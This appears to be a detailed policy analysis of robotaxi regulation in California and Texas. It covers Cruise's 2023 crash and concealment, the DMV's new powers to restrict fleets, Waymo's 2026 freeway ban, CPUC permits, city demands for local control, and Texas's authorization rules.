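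In early November, Cruise recalled the driving systems in 950 cars. It said the cars could pull over after some collisions when they should stay where they are, particularly if a pedestrian is low on the ground in front of the car. Cruise fixed the defect with a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary on October 2, and it promised to install the update before its driverless cars returned to the road.

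Cruise paid penalties to three agencies for how it had reported the crash. In December 2023, the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be sanctioned for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise offered $75,000 and asked for mediation. The CPUC (2024) refused because Cruise was the only party to that part of the case and had no one to negotiate with.

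Cruise paid the CPUC $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which it had withheld information. This was the most the CPUC could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024) reported that the CPUC had turned down San Francisco's request for an independent investigation and relied on the report that Cruise had commissioned. Relying on that report was a mistake because Quinn Emanuel, which wrote it, hadn't interviewed the CPUC analyst whose recollection of the phone call contradicted Cruise's.

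In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. In November, it agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine in a deal with the Justice Department that allowed it to avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions. As part of that deal, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. This admission goes further than Quinn Emanuel's finding in January that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead.

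The three penalties total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that SFist reported Cruise paid the injured woman. They were far less than the cost of running the company without a driverless business. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

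During 2024, Cruise put some cars back on the road in other states with people behind the wheel, but it never resumed its driverless service. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since 2016. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The suspension made both problems worse because Cruise lost more than a year of driverless operation while Waymo kept growing. Still, GM chose to close the business, and a more patient owner might have kept trying to regain the permits.

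### The defect, the concealment and the DMV's response

The defect alone justified taking the driverless cars off the road. On October 3, Cruise's engineering and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided against it, citing the cars' overall safety record and calling the crash an extremely rare event.

Cruise counted the collision as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. That record gives some indication of how often its cars would hit people, although one injury is too few to estimate a reliable rate. It is of very little use for predicting what a car would do afterward, because Cruise had only one known case of a driverless car running over a pedestrian, and in that case the car drove on with her underneath.

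When Vogt appealed to the DMV's director, he asked whether the department really wanted to suspend a permit over an accident that a human driver had caused. The Nissan's driver had caused the first collision and then fled, but the suspension was about the pullover, which the Cruise car began after it had stopped, with no human driver involved.

If the defect had been the only problem, the suspension might have been short, since Cruise had a software remedy within about ten days of the order. The concealment made the suspension much harder to end. The DMV relied on Cruise for video, data and an explanation of what the software had done. Cruise didn't file a collision report for this crash because it had concluded that the DMV's form applied only to test vehicles, so the department depended on what the company chose to tell it in meetings and emails. Once the DMV stopped trusting those accounts,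 it had good reason to want more than Cruise's word that the new software worked.

The order therefore addressed both the defect and the concealment, as did the DMV's questions to Cruise. The San Francisco City Attorney welcomed the decision and called on the CPUC to reverse its approval of unlimited robotaxi expansion in the city (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023).

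A milder measure would have dealt with only part of the problem. Another cut in the fleet would have left the same pullover flaw in every remaining car. The DMV could have asked Cruise to keep its cars still after any collision until a remote assistant had checked the scene. That would have reduced the danger, but the department would have had to trust the company to comply. The state's newer powers to restrict a fleet's size, locations or speeds wouldn't have fixed the flaw either, though lower speeds might have made the first impact less severe.

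Suspending only the driverless permits was proportionate, because Cruise could keep developing its software with a person in the car to intervene. The lack of an end date is harder to defend. The DMV needed time to check Cruise's answers, but its order set no deadline for deciding on a request to reinstate the permits. A deadline of, say, 60 days after a complete application would have helped Cruise and GM plan without obliging the DMV to approve the request.

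The DMV was also slow to act. It had the full video on October 13 but let Cruise's driverless cars operate for another 11 days before suspending the permits under a power meant for immediate risks. It could have asked Cruise to pause while it investigated, just as it had asked Cruise to shrink its fleet within a day of the fire engine crash in August.

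## Restricting a fleet without suspending it

When the DMV wanted fewer Cruise cars in San Francisco in August 2023, it had to ask the company to agree. Its only formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. By June 2026, it had used them against only two companies, according to the California State Assembly. One was Cruise, and the other was Pony.ai, which lost its permit after a test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021.

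The 2026 rules let the California DMV restrict a fleet without suspending it. In November, the DMV used them to bar Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways while still allowing them on city streets.

### What the DMV can order

Section 228.22 of the California DMV's deployment rules lets the DMV restrict a fleet when a problem doesn't call for a full suspension. The DMV can reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in an area, shorten its hours, or require a test driver or support person on board. It can also shrink the operational design domain by excluding a neighborhood, a type of road or a kind of weather. Speed isn't on the section's list of restrictions, but the list is open-ended and a design domain normally includes speeds, so the DMV could almost certainly lower the cars' maximum speed.

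| What the DMV wants to do | In 2023 | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shrink a fleet | Ask the company to agree | Order it |
| Keep cars off some roads or out of bad weather | Ask the company to agree | Order it |
| Put a person back in the car | Suspend the driverless permits | Order it as a restriction |
| Get crash reports from a deployed fleet | Companies had no duty to send them | Companies must send the reports they give NHTSA |
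| Investigate an incident | Rely on meetings and emails | Issue a formal demand for information |

The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before it restricts, suspends or revokes a deployment permit. The grounds for doing so include misleading information, an unanswered request for information, an unreasonable risk to the public, and any breach of the deployment rules. A company that requests a hearing within ten days gets one before the order takes effect.

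The DMV can skip the notice if a company has misrepresented safety information, used driving functions it didn't disclose, or created an "imminent hazard". It can also immediately suspend cars that are under an open federal recall of their driving system, which could be the whole fleet. As with Cruise's deployment permit in 2023, the company then has five days to request a hearing, and the order stays in force in the meantime.

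The DMV's director or an appointed DMV employee runs the hearing and may consider only whether the listed grounds exist. Waymo could dispute that its cars are an imminent hazard, but it probably couldn't argue that a narrower restriction would have been enough. This limit made sense when the DMV had a single, severe measure available, but now that it can choose among several, a company should be able to challenge its choice.

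To get a restriction lifted, the company submits data describing how it has fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules still set no deadline for its decision.

The DMV can make formal demands for information to counter the kind of concealment Cruise practiced. It can ask for video, software versions and a list of similar incidents, and can set a short deadline if it suspects an imminent hazard. The section on crash reports is less well designed because it specifically mentions sensor data from the 30 seconds before a collision, but Cruise's car dragged the pedestrian afterward. The DMV can also ask for later footage, and should every time.

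### Notices for traffic violations

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a robotaxi make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket because the car had no driver. Since July 1, 2026, AB 1777 has allowed officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" in such cases.

The officer fills out a form with the alleged violation, the time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the car was driving itself. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the form with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company employee at the scene. The company must send it to the California DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that misses the deadline, according to the agency's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements*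 (2026).

The rules attach no fine to these notices, though news reports often call them tickets. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV reviews each incident, and DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the manufacturer is responsible for correcting the car's behavior. The California State Assembly's hearing paper found it unclear what the DMV would do after its review.

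The paper also noted that police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice. That is true only after a traffic stop, when the DMV depends on the company to report its own violation. If the officer issues the notice without stopping the car, the rules require that both the company and the DMV get copies. Police departments should send the DMV a copy in every case.

Koopman told Rodriguez (2026), in *Driverless cars can now get citations*, that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company. If one Waymo ride in a thousand led to a $300 ticket, the cost would average 30 cents a ride. Koopman saw some validity in the argument that keeping score is enough to motivate a company, but said that what matters is what happens as a result.

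Losing access to freeways hurts a company far more than a notice does, so the notices will probably matter most as evidence for restrictions. Because a fleet shares its software, ten notices for the same illegal turn probably come from one fault. Section 228.42, which governs the notices, doesn't set a number that triggers a permit review or require the DMV to publish totals. Publishing each company's notices per million miles would at least let the public compare companies.

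### The Waymo freeway order

Waymo had driven on California's highways for years before it began offering the public freeway rides in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active freeway construction zones. One passenger wrote that the car had gone through cones, swerved around huge trucks and sped away from police (post reproduced in Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

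Waymo paused its freeway rides and recalled its software to improve how the cars handled closures and construction. By July 29, its cars were starting to drive on freeways again (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280 in the city, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break, a maneuver officers use to slow all the traffic behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

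The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on November 11. Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. The restriction bars driverless service and driverless testing on California freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Waymo said it was continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

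Waymo also said that the US 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The first point is fair, but the second is weak because three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault. Groveman also told KQED in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the November incidents came after "prior restrictions and corrective actions" that followed the ones in May, so the problem had recurred despite attempts to fix it. It isn't clear what those earlier restrictions were.

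To return, Waymo must show the DMV that it has corrected the problems. According to Potter, this means proving that its driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. The DMV gave no timeline.

The order applies only in California, but on the same day Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere it offered them. Those places were the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was sensible if the cars in those cities run the same software, and Waymo acted faster than Cruise, which paused nationally two days after the DMV suspended its permits. But the pause outside California was voluntary, so Waymo can end it there whenever it likes.

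The national pause was still in place on November 20, when Anderson (2026) covered it in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S*. There seems to be no report that the service had returned by December 5.

The public learned about the order only on November 17, six days after it took effect. In 2023, the DMV announced Cruise's suspension the day it took effect. If Waymo received its order on November 11, its time to request a hearing ran out before the public knew about the order. Road crews and officials in other states had good reason to want the information sooner, and the DMV should publish such orders when it issues them.

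### What a partial order gains and costs

The order left most of Waymo's business intact. People in San Francisco and Los Angeles could still get rides on city streets, and Waymo could keep working on the software with someone in the car to intervene. The DMV may also be able to impose a milder measure more quickly. The agency restricted Waymo five days after the second incident, but took 22 days to suspend Cruise after the October 2023 crash. Cruise's concealment accounts for part of that difference.

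Keeping robotaxis off freeways has shifted some of the risk elsewhere. A trip that would have used the freeway now takes city streets, which usually have more intersections and pedestrians, or the passenger finds another ride.

A partial order also works only if the regulator can identify what is unsafe and set a limit that keeps the cars away from it. The DMV's finding was about construction zones, but its order covers freeways. A ban on entering construction zones would have relied on the cars to recognize them, which is what they had failed to do. Waymo's cars can identify freeways from a map, so they can reliably follow the limit the DMV chose.

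That boundary doesn't match the hazard exactly. It closes long stretches of freeway that have no roadwork, but the cars can still encounter road crews on city streets. Lower speeds are a reasonable justification for allowing the cars there, but the DMV should ask Waymo how often they enter closed work zones on those streets.

The I-280 incident may have had a different cause, since the Waymo was trying to pass moving police vehicles, not driving into a closed work zone. If so, fixing how Waymo's cars handle closures might not stop them from trying to pass a traffic break. The DMV needs enough data to determine whether the two kinds of incident have the same cause.

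Judging the repair will be harder still, as the return in July showed. A company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must first test for 25,000 miles, but the rules set no minimum for getting a restricted one back. Even 25,000 miles would prove very little about a rare mistake. Suppose that Waymo's cars enter a closed work zone once in every million freeway miles:

- If the repair did nothing, a 25,000-mile test would still have about a 97.5% chance of going perfectly.
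- To be 95% confident that the rate had fallen below one in a million, Waymo would need about three million miles without an incursion.

Counting work zones is more efficient than counting miles. If the cars handled 300 varied closures without a mistake, the DMV could be 95% confident that they would fail at fewer than 1% of similar ones. That isn't good enough for a large fleet, because a 1% failure rate would mean two incursions a night if its cars passed 200 closures a night. Waymo should also replay the May and November incidents in simulation, and show that the old software fails and the new software doesn't. The DMV should choose some of the test closures itself, so that Waymo can't tune its software to them in advance.

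In its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard exists for automated driving systems. It requires companies to describe the evidence behind their safety cases, but not to submit all of it. The DMV can bring in outside experts to review a safety case, and a repair that has already failed once is a good reason to do so.

The DMV also dropped a proposal to require companies to report material changes to their safety cases within ten business days. Companies had objected that "material" was unclear and that the requirement was burdensome. Without it, a later software update could undo the repair, and the DMV might not find out unless it asked.

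The DMV could reduce that risk by lifting the restriction in stages. It can limit hours and fleet size, so it could admit a few dozen cars to the freeways during the day, when there are usually fewer construction closures, and allow night driving only after those cars had built up a clean record. Waymo would get some of its freeway business back sooner, and if the repair failed again, fewer road workers would be in danger.

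## CPUC permits and San Francisco's fight for local control

Waymo needs permits from both the DMV and the CPUC to charge for driverless rides, and San Francisco controls neither. The city has spent more than three years asking the state to limit robotaxis on its streets, and other cities now want the power to decide for themselves.

### What the CPUC requires

The CPUC's rules focus on passengers. A company must file a passenger safety plan that explains how it will protect riders in a car with no driver. Companies with deployment permits also submit quarterly data. According to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance, the data cover pickup and drop-off locations, wheelchair-accessible rides, service to disadvantaged communities, miles traveled, and fuel and charging.

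Those figures could show that a neighborhood had poor service, but not that a robotaxi had blocked a fire station. In late 2024, the CPUC began requiring reports on individual incidents, including stoppages and citations, according to Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements*. Companies must also report any collision to the CPUC and NHTSA within one day. Even so, a CPUC judge had to ask how many cars had stopped in the December 2025 blackout. The stoppage reports will be much more useful if they arrive quickly and show how long each car stood still.

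The CPUC can suspend or revoke the permit of a company that breaks its rules, or instead fine it up to $7,500 per violation. A violation is also a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, up to three months in jail, or both. These fines are tiny for a large company. A $7,500 fine equals about 15 cents for each of the roughly 51,000 rides Waymo gives in California each day. Suspension is a more serious threat because it stops the company from collecting fares in the state.

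### The current rulemaking

The CPUC opened a rulemaking on robotaxi passenger service on August 28, 2025, four months before the blackout. The blackout led the commission to add stalled cars to the proceeding. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) and reply comments two weeks later, the city answered the judge's questions about the stoppages and their effect on police, firefighters and other responders.

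The most important change for firefighters would be to require the emergency plans and joint exercises that San Francisco proposed. A company's right to charge fares would then depend on how its cars affect street conditions as well as how it treats its passengers.

On September 4, Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a proposed decision, the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), on one part of the proceeding. A proposed decision binds companies only if the commissioners vote to adopt it.

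### The vote of August 10, 2023

The CPUC's deployment program grew out of Commissioner Genevieve Shiroma's proposal, *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020). By early 2023, Cruise could charge for driverless rides in part of San Francisco between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo could charge only when a safety driver was in the car. Both companies asked to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour.

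City transportation officials protested in January 2023. They wanted the companies to expand in steps and to share more data about cars that stopped in traffic, but they didn't ask for a ban. The CPUC postponed its decision twice that summer. Three days before the vote, it heard from the companies and from city officials, including the fire chief.

On August 10, after hours of public comment, the commissioners approved both requests by three votes to one, with one commissioner absent. The majority reasoned that the companies had met the conditions of the deployment program and that the DMV, rather than the CPUC, was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely. Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but he believed the technology could make roads safer.

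Shiroma cast the only dissenting vote because she wanted the companies to explain first why their cars kept interfering with emergency crews. She had proposed the program under which the companies applied, so hostility to robotaxis is an unlikely reason for her dissent.

She was right that the commission lacked information it needed, since the companies hadn't disclosed how often their cars stopped unexpectedly. Under the majority's division of labor, the DMV examined the driving and the CPUC examined the passenger service, but neither decided how often a city should have to accept robotaxis blocking its fire engines. The legislature later made a similar point, writing in SB 1246's findings that neither agency is responsible for "comprehensively balancing the full range of public interests" at stake.

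### The rehearing request and the lawsuit

Within a week of the vote, San Francisco's city attorney asked the CPUC to pause the approvals, and in September the city applied for a rehearing. It argued that the commission had allowed an unlimited expansion without dealing properly with the hazards that city agencies had documented.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023. Waymo's approval stayed in place, so the city sued the CPUC over it that December. Waymo kept its permit despite the lawsuit, and in June 2024 it opened its San Francisco service to anyone with its app.

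In March 2024, CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion to Los Angeles and the peninsula south of San Francisco despite objections from other local governments. The CPUC must consider the arguments in a city's protest, but the city has no veto.

### SB 915 and the cities that want a veto

Senator Cortese's 2024 bill, SB 915, would have required a robotaxi service to get local authorization before operating within a city or county. Local ordinances could have limited the number of cars and their hours. The bill passed the Senate, but the Assembly Transportation Committee held it, so it never reached a vote of the full Assembly.

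Support for local control continued after the bill. In September 2025, the Los Angeles Department of Transportation's *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* recommended that the city council support state and federal bills that favor local control over robotaxi deployment. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hail drivers and local officials also asked the CPUC to hand regulation to local leaders.

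San Diego has pushed hardest for local control in 2026. Its transit board voted almost unanimously in January to oppose robotaxi expansion without local regulation or oversight, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The board wanted communities to have the right to vote on whether to allow robotaxis. Times of San Diego (2026) reported that the board would also file protests with the CPUC and the DMV and try to keep driverless cars from serving the airport. In August, the CPUC still approved the filing that Hubbard links to Waymo's expansion into San Diego.

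The city council followed on September 14 with a unanimous resolution urging the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026), written before the vote, reported that the resolution also backed protections for workers and a federal bill, H.R. 10033, that would require robotaxi companies to coordinate with emergency agencies. Murga's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) reported that local transportation officials renewed their demand in November, after the DMV's freeway order and an incident at a San Diego trolley station.

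These votes are requests to the state and do not themselves restrict any robotaxis. In San Diego, they are partly about jobs. Councilmember Sean Elo-Rivera, who proposed the transit board's resolution, objected to companies replacing people with machines to raise profits. Jobs are a legitimate subject for a city council, but a city with veto power could use it on those grounds to keep out a robotaxi service with an excellent safety record.

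### What a city can do now

A California city can't issue or revoke a robotaxi permit, cap a fleet or set its hours. It does have several smaller powers:

- Its police can issue notices of noncompliance for traffic violations, and its emergency officials can send geofencing messages.
- It can close streets for construction or events, and ask companies to keep their cars farther away.
- It can set terms on property it owns. San Francisco owns its international airport, which gave Waymo a permit in 2025 that began with testing and allowed passenger service only in later phases.
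- Its lawyers can take part in CPUC proceedings and, in some cases, prosecute a company.

A state law that predates robotaxis lets the attorney general, a district attorney or a city attorney prosecute violations connected with a transaction in which a charter-party carrier transports passengers. The Assembly committee's analysts cited this power in July 2026 as evidence that strong enforcement options already existed.

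This approach may be less useful than claimed. The connection to a transaction is clear when a Waymo breaks the law while carrying a paying passenger, but if an empty Waymo blocks an ambulance between trips, the company could argue that there was no transaction. This is a large gap, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California are driven without a rider. A prosecutor would also need to identify a law that the company had broken, and a stop caused by the software's failure to interpret a situation may not violate one.

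### Suing under SB 1246

From July 2028, SB 1246 will give city attorneys and county counsels a clearer case. A city will be able to sue over violations inside its limits, and a county over those in its unincorporated areas. The penalties will go to whichever government sues, which matters because local agencies pay for the staff who deal with stalled cars. First responders had to move two cars themselves during the blackout, even though Waymo sent its own crews, according to Conklin, who lobbies for the League of California Cities.

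Legislators narrowed the power considerably before they passed it. The Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed the March version, and the Assembly committee analyzed the June version.

| Version of SB 1246 | What a city or county could penalize | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Breaches of the company's permit, inadequate remote staffing, and obstructions of more than five minutes | $1,000 to $10,000, depending on the violation |
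| June 2026 | Violations of the bill, the deployment permit or operating regulations, and emergency obstructions of more than 30 minutes | $5,000 or $10,000 |
| Final law | Failure to send technicians or report a fleetwide failure, and emergency obstructions that last more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician | $5,000 or $10,000 |

Under the March version, three violations would also have been grounds for suspending a company's permit or shrinking its fleet. The final law leaves those decisions to the state agencies.

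Cortese's office and the bill's sponsor had wanted cities to enforce the penalties much as they enforce traffic violations. The Senate committee warned that a court would probably not read the bill that way, and the final text requires cities to sue. Small cases would therefore lose money, because a city could easily spend more than $10,000 on lawyers to recover $10,000 for one blocked fire engine.

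If 20 robotaxis obstructed emergency crews for more than 30 minutes after officials requested technicians, and the company didn't send any, the city could seek up to $200,000 for the obstructions and $100,000 for the failures to dispatch. The judge would have to consider whether the violations were isolated or repeated when setting the amount.

A federal law could take this power away before any city uses it. The Senate committee noted that the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would override all state and local rules for autonomous vehicles, but it called the bill's passage speculative.

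### San Francisco's plan to charge companies

San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan didn't want to wait for state law. In July 2026, she told ABC7 San Francisco that she was working on a "cost recovery fee" for cases where a robotaxi impedes an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting the measure, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect by the end of the year. There seems to be no report that the Board of Supervisors had passed it by early December.

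The charge would be a cost recovery fee, though the broadcaster's headline called it a fine. Unlike a fine, which is meant to punish, a cost recovery fee generally can't exceed the city's costs. If a robotaxi holds up a four-person engine crew for ten minutes, the city loses 40 minutes of labor, worth $100 at $150 an hour for each firefighter. The charge would repay the fire department but would hardly change how Waymo designs its cars.

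The measure also faces a legal obstacle. California's Vehicle Code generally bars cities from adding their own fines or fees for violations the code already covers, unless a state law allows it. San Francisco could argue that it is billing for a service, not punishing a traffic violation. SB 1246 won't settle the argument, because it preserves a city's "other enforcement authorities" but doesn't create new ones.

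### The case for local control

Cities argue that they should have more power over robotaxis because they bear the consequences. If a Waymo operating under state permits stops in front of Engine 2, the city's firefighters have to find another way out. Local officials also know which streets serve hospitals and where crowds gather after a fireworks show.

Events after the 2023 vote support much of the city's argument. A fire engine hit a Cruise car one week later, and the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 75 days after the vote. The stepwise expansion the city had requested would have put fewer people at risk while the state learned more about the cars. The 2025 blackout also supported the city's concern about scale.

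The CPUC's vote didn't cause the crash that ended Cruise's service. The vote was about fares, and the car that dragged the pedestrian had no passengers. Cruise could probably have had that car on the street under its DMV permit even if the commissioners had voted no. The city had also complained mainly about cars that stopped and blocked the way, while the most serious defect made a car move when it should have stayed still.

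Waymo's record since the vote is a better argument against a local veto. Its cars have had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and fire department reports suggest fewer incidents per emergency call than in 2023. Mayor Lurie told ABC7 that the city had "seen improvements over the last couple of years". If San Francisco had vetoed both companies in 2023, it would have stopped Cruise's dangerous cars but also delayed a service that probably prevented injuries.

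### The case for state control

Companies warn of a patchwork of local rules. Opponents of SB 1246 told the Senate committee that local penalties would lead to uneven enforcement under a system designed for state regulators. A local permit requirement would go further by letting cities refuse service. California has more than 480 cities, and a trip from San Francisco to San Jose passes through over a dozen of them. If one city along the way refused a permit, it could cut the route, especially now that Waymo's driverless cars can't use freeways. R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (2026), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, calls the state's permitting slow and bureaucratic, and hundreds of local permits would make it slower.

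This objection is strong against a veto but weak against local limits on particular streets or hours. Robotaxis already follow detailed map boundaries. Waymo's cars, for example, stay off California's freeways. A rule that closed the block around a fire station to them would be easy to program and wouldn't divide the state into separate markets.

The opponents' own example also shows that uniform rules can work poorly in some places. They objected to an early version of SB 1246 that required technicians to arrive within ten minutes everywhere, because some California highways have more than 60 miles between exits and the average Los Angeles commute takes nearly 32 minutes. They were right, but the problem was using a single deadline for the whole state, and the final law requires the DMV to consider location and traffic.

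Cities have only some of the expertise needed to oversee robotaxis. San Francisco has no laboratory for testing driving software, and it couldn't have found the tracking errors in Cruise's system without the company's data. But in the briefings after the October 2023 crash, city transportation, police and fire officials were the only ones who asked whether the pedestrian was under the car when it moved. Firefighters and police have plenty of practice at the careful attention to the street needed to spot that danger.

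The state should therefore keep the permits, since every car in a fleet runs the same software and one agency can examine it for everyone. But cities need more influence over the permit conditions. For example, a city could have the right to request a restriction on particular streets or hours, backed by incident records, and the DMV would have to answer in writing within 30 days. San Francisco could have used this procedure in early 2023, when its firefighters were already writing reports about Cruise and the state had no duty to act on them.

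## Rules in Texas, Arizona and other states

Texas cities have even less power over robotaxis than San Francisco. A 2017 state law, SB 2205, barred them from regulating self-driving cars, and companies didn't need state authorization until 2026. Arizona also relies mainly on companies' own statements that their cars can drive legally. In both states, police and firefighters depend more on companies' voluntary cooperation than they do in California.

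### Asking for cooperation in Austin

A 2017 Texas law let a car drive itself with nobody inside if it could obey traffic laws, met federal standards, had a recording device, and was registered and insured. Cities could not require companies to share data or to keep their cars out of certain areas, according to Austin Monitor's *Mobility Committee laments state law curtailing city's power over driverless car companies* (2023).

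Austin instead had to ask companies to keep their cars from obstructing first responders. According to a city memo quoted in the Austin Monitor (2023), the city had about 125 self-driving cars, which could have trouble following police officers' directions. City staff had already spoken to the companies about cars that blocked first responders. After hearing from San Francisco about a car that delayed a fire engine at its station, Austin fire officials pressed Cruise to prevent the same problem (Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles* (2023)).

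The city later automated some of these requests. When an emergency comes in, its dispatch system emails the companies, and the city expects them to keep their cars at least 1,000 feet away for an hour (Bray 2025, *Autonomous Vehicle Update*, a presentation to a city commission). This works much like California's emergency geofencing message, but no Texas law requires a company to act on the email.

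### What a company must file in Texas

SB 2807, which the legislature passed in 2025, requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The state's rules took effect on February 27, 2026, and companies had to comply from May 28. People who use their own self-driving cars privately don't need authorization.

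The application asks for the company's contact details and the identification number, year, make and model of each vehicle. Under Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, the company or the manufacturer must also state in writing that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic law
- has a recording device
- complies with federal law, including vehicle safety standards
- can reach a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails
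- has a Texas registration and title
- has the required insurance

The Texas DMV must approve any complete application. Authorization is free and doesn't expire. Texas doesn't require a set number of test miles or a safety case, so its process is closer to registration than to California's permits. Operating without authorization is a misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offense.

The fallback requirement is especially limited. Texas defines a minimal risk condition almost exactly as California does, but a company doesn't have to explain how its cars reach one, whether they leave the travel lanes, or what they do if they lose contact with remote staff. The requirement also covers only failures that leave the system unable to drive. A robotaxi that can't complete a U-turn and stops across the street may not have failed in that sense, so the company's statement could be true even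 if the car is blocking an ambulance.

The company must also give the Texas Department of Public Safety a first responder interaction plan. The plan must explain how to contact a support specialist who is available whenever the vehicle is operating, how to remove and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The law sets no deadline for the specialist to answer, so a 53-minute hold like the one responders experienced during San Francisco's blackout would not break any time limit in Texas.

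The Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 18 plans from 16 companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. The single list helps, but a firefighter still has to know which plan applies to the car in the road.

SB 2807 also exempts robotaxis, such as Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, from the rule that cars used for app-based rides must have four doors. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported in September that passengers can't control the car in an emergency. An officer who gets in can't drive it out of the way either.

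### What the cities asked for

Austin and Dallas asked Texas for more while the state was writing its rules. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) records their requests and the department's answers.

| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| Training for local responders before a company starts service | Outside the department's authority |
| A 24-hour emergency contact to help set up exclusion zones | Outside its authority |
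| A label on each car with a code linking to its responder plan | Outside its authority |
| Notice when a car has no driver controls | Outside its authority |
| Crash history as part of the application | Outside its authority |
| Clarification of whether a company must report each car it adds | Yes, within 30 days |

The department was probably right about most of these limits, because SB 2807 specifies what an application must contain. The legislature should change that. A 24-hour contact and a label would cost companies very little, and emergency crews need to know before they reach a Cybercab that nobody can drive it away.

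Some companies brief first responders voluntarily. Waymo met with San Antonio's police and fire departments in late 2025 to show them its vehicles, a city spokesperson told The Texas Tribune (2026). Both departments have quick-reference guidance on contacting a company and redirecting its cars. Dallas was still working out its procedures in March 2026.

### How Texas can suspend a company

The Texas DMV can act against a company on safety grounds only if a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. The DMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026) explains that serious bodily injury means death, a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement, or a lasting loss of bodily function. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine for half an hour might not meet this standard, even if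 the same delay could have killed someone in a different emergency.

The department must first send the company a notice that includes its evidence and gives a reasonable period to correct the problem. If the company corrects it and certifies how, the case ends. Otherwise the department decides whether to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorization, and the company can ask it to review that decision. The sanction takes effect only after the review, or on the 11th day if the company doesn't request one.

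Suppose the department gives a company 14 days to fix a dangerous fault, and both sides then use all the time the law allows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The department sends its notice |
| 14 | The company hasn't certified a fix, so the department issues a decision |
| 24 | The company requests a review |
| 34 | The department upholds its decision, and the sanction takes effect |
| 44 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
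| 94 | The sanction ends automatically if the company requested a hearing and none has taken place |

The cars can legally keep driving for the first 34 days. The department could shorten this period by allowing one day for the fix and finishing its review immediately, but the company would still have ten days to request that review. California's DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving five days after the second November incident, and it could have acted sooner.

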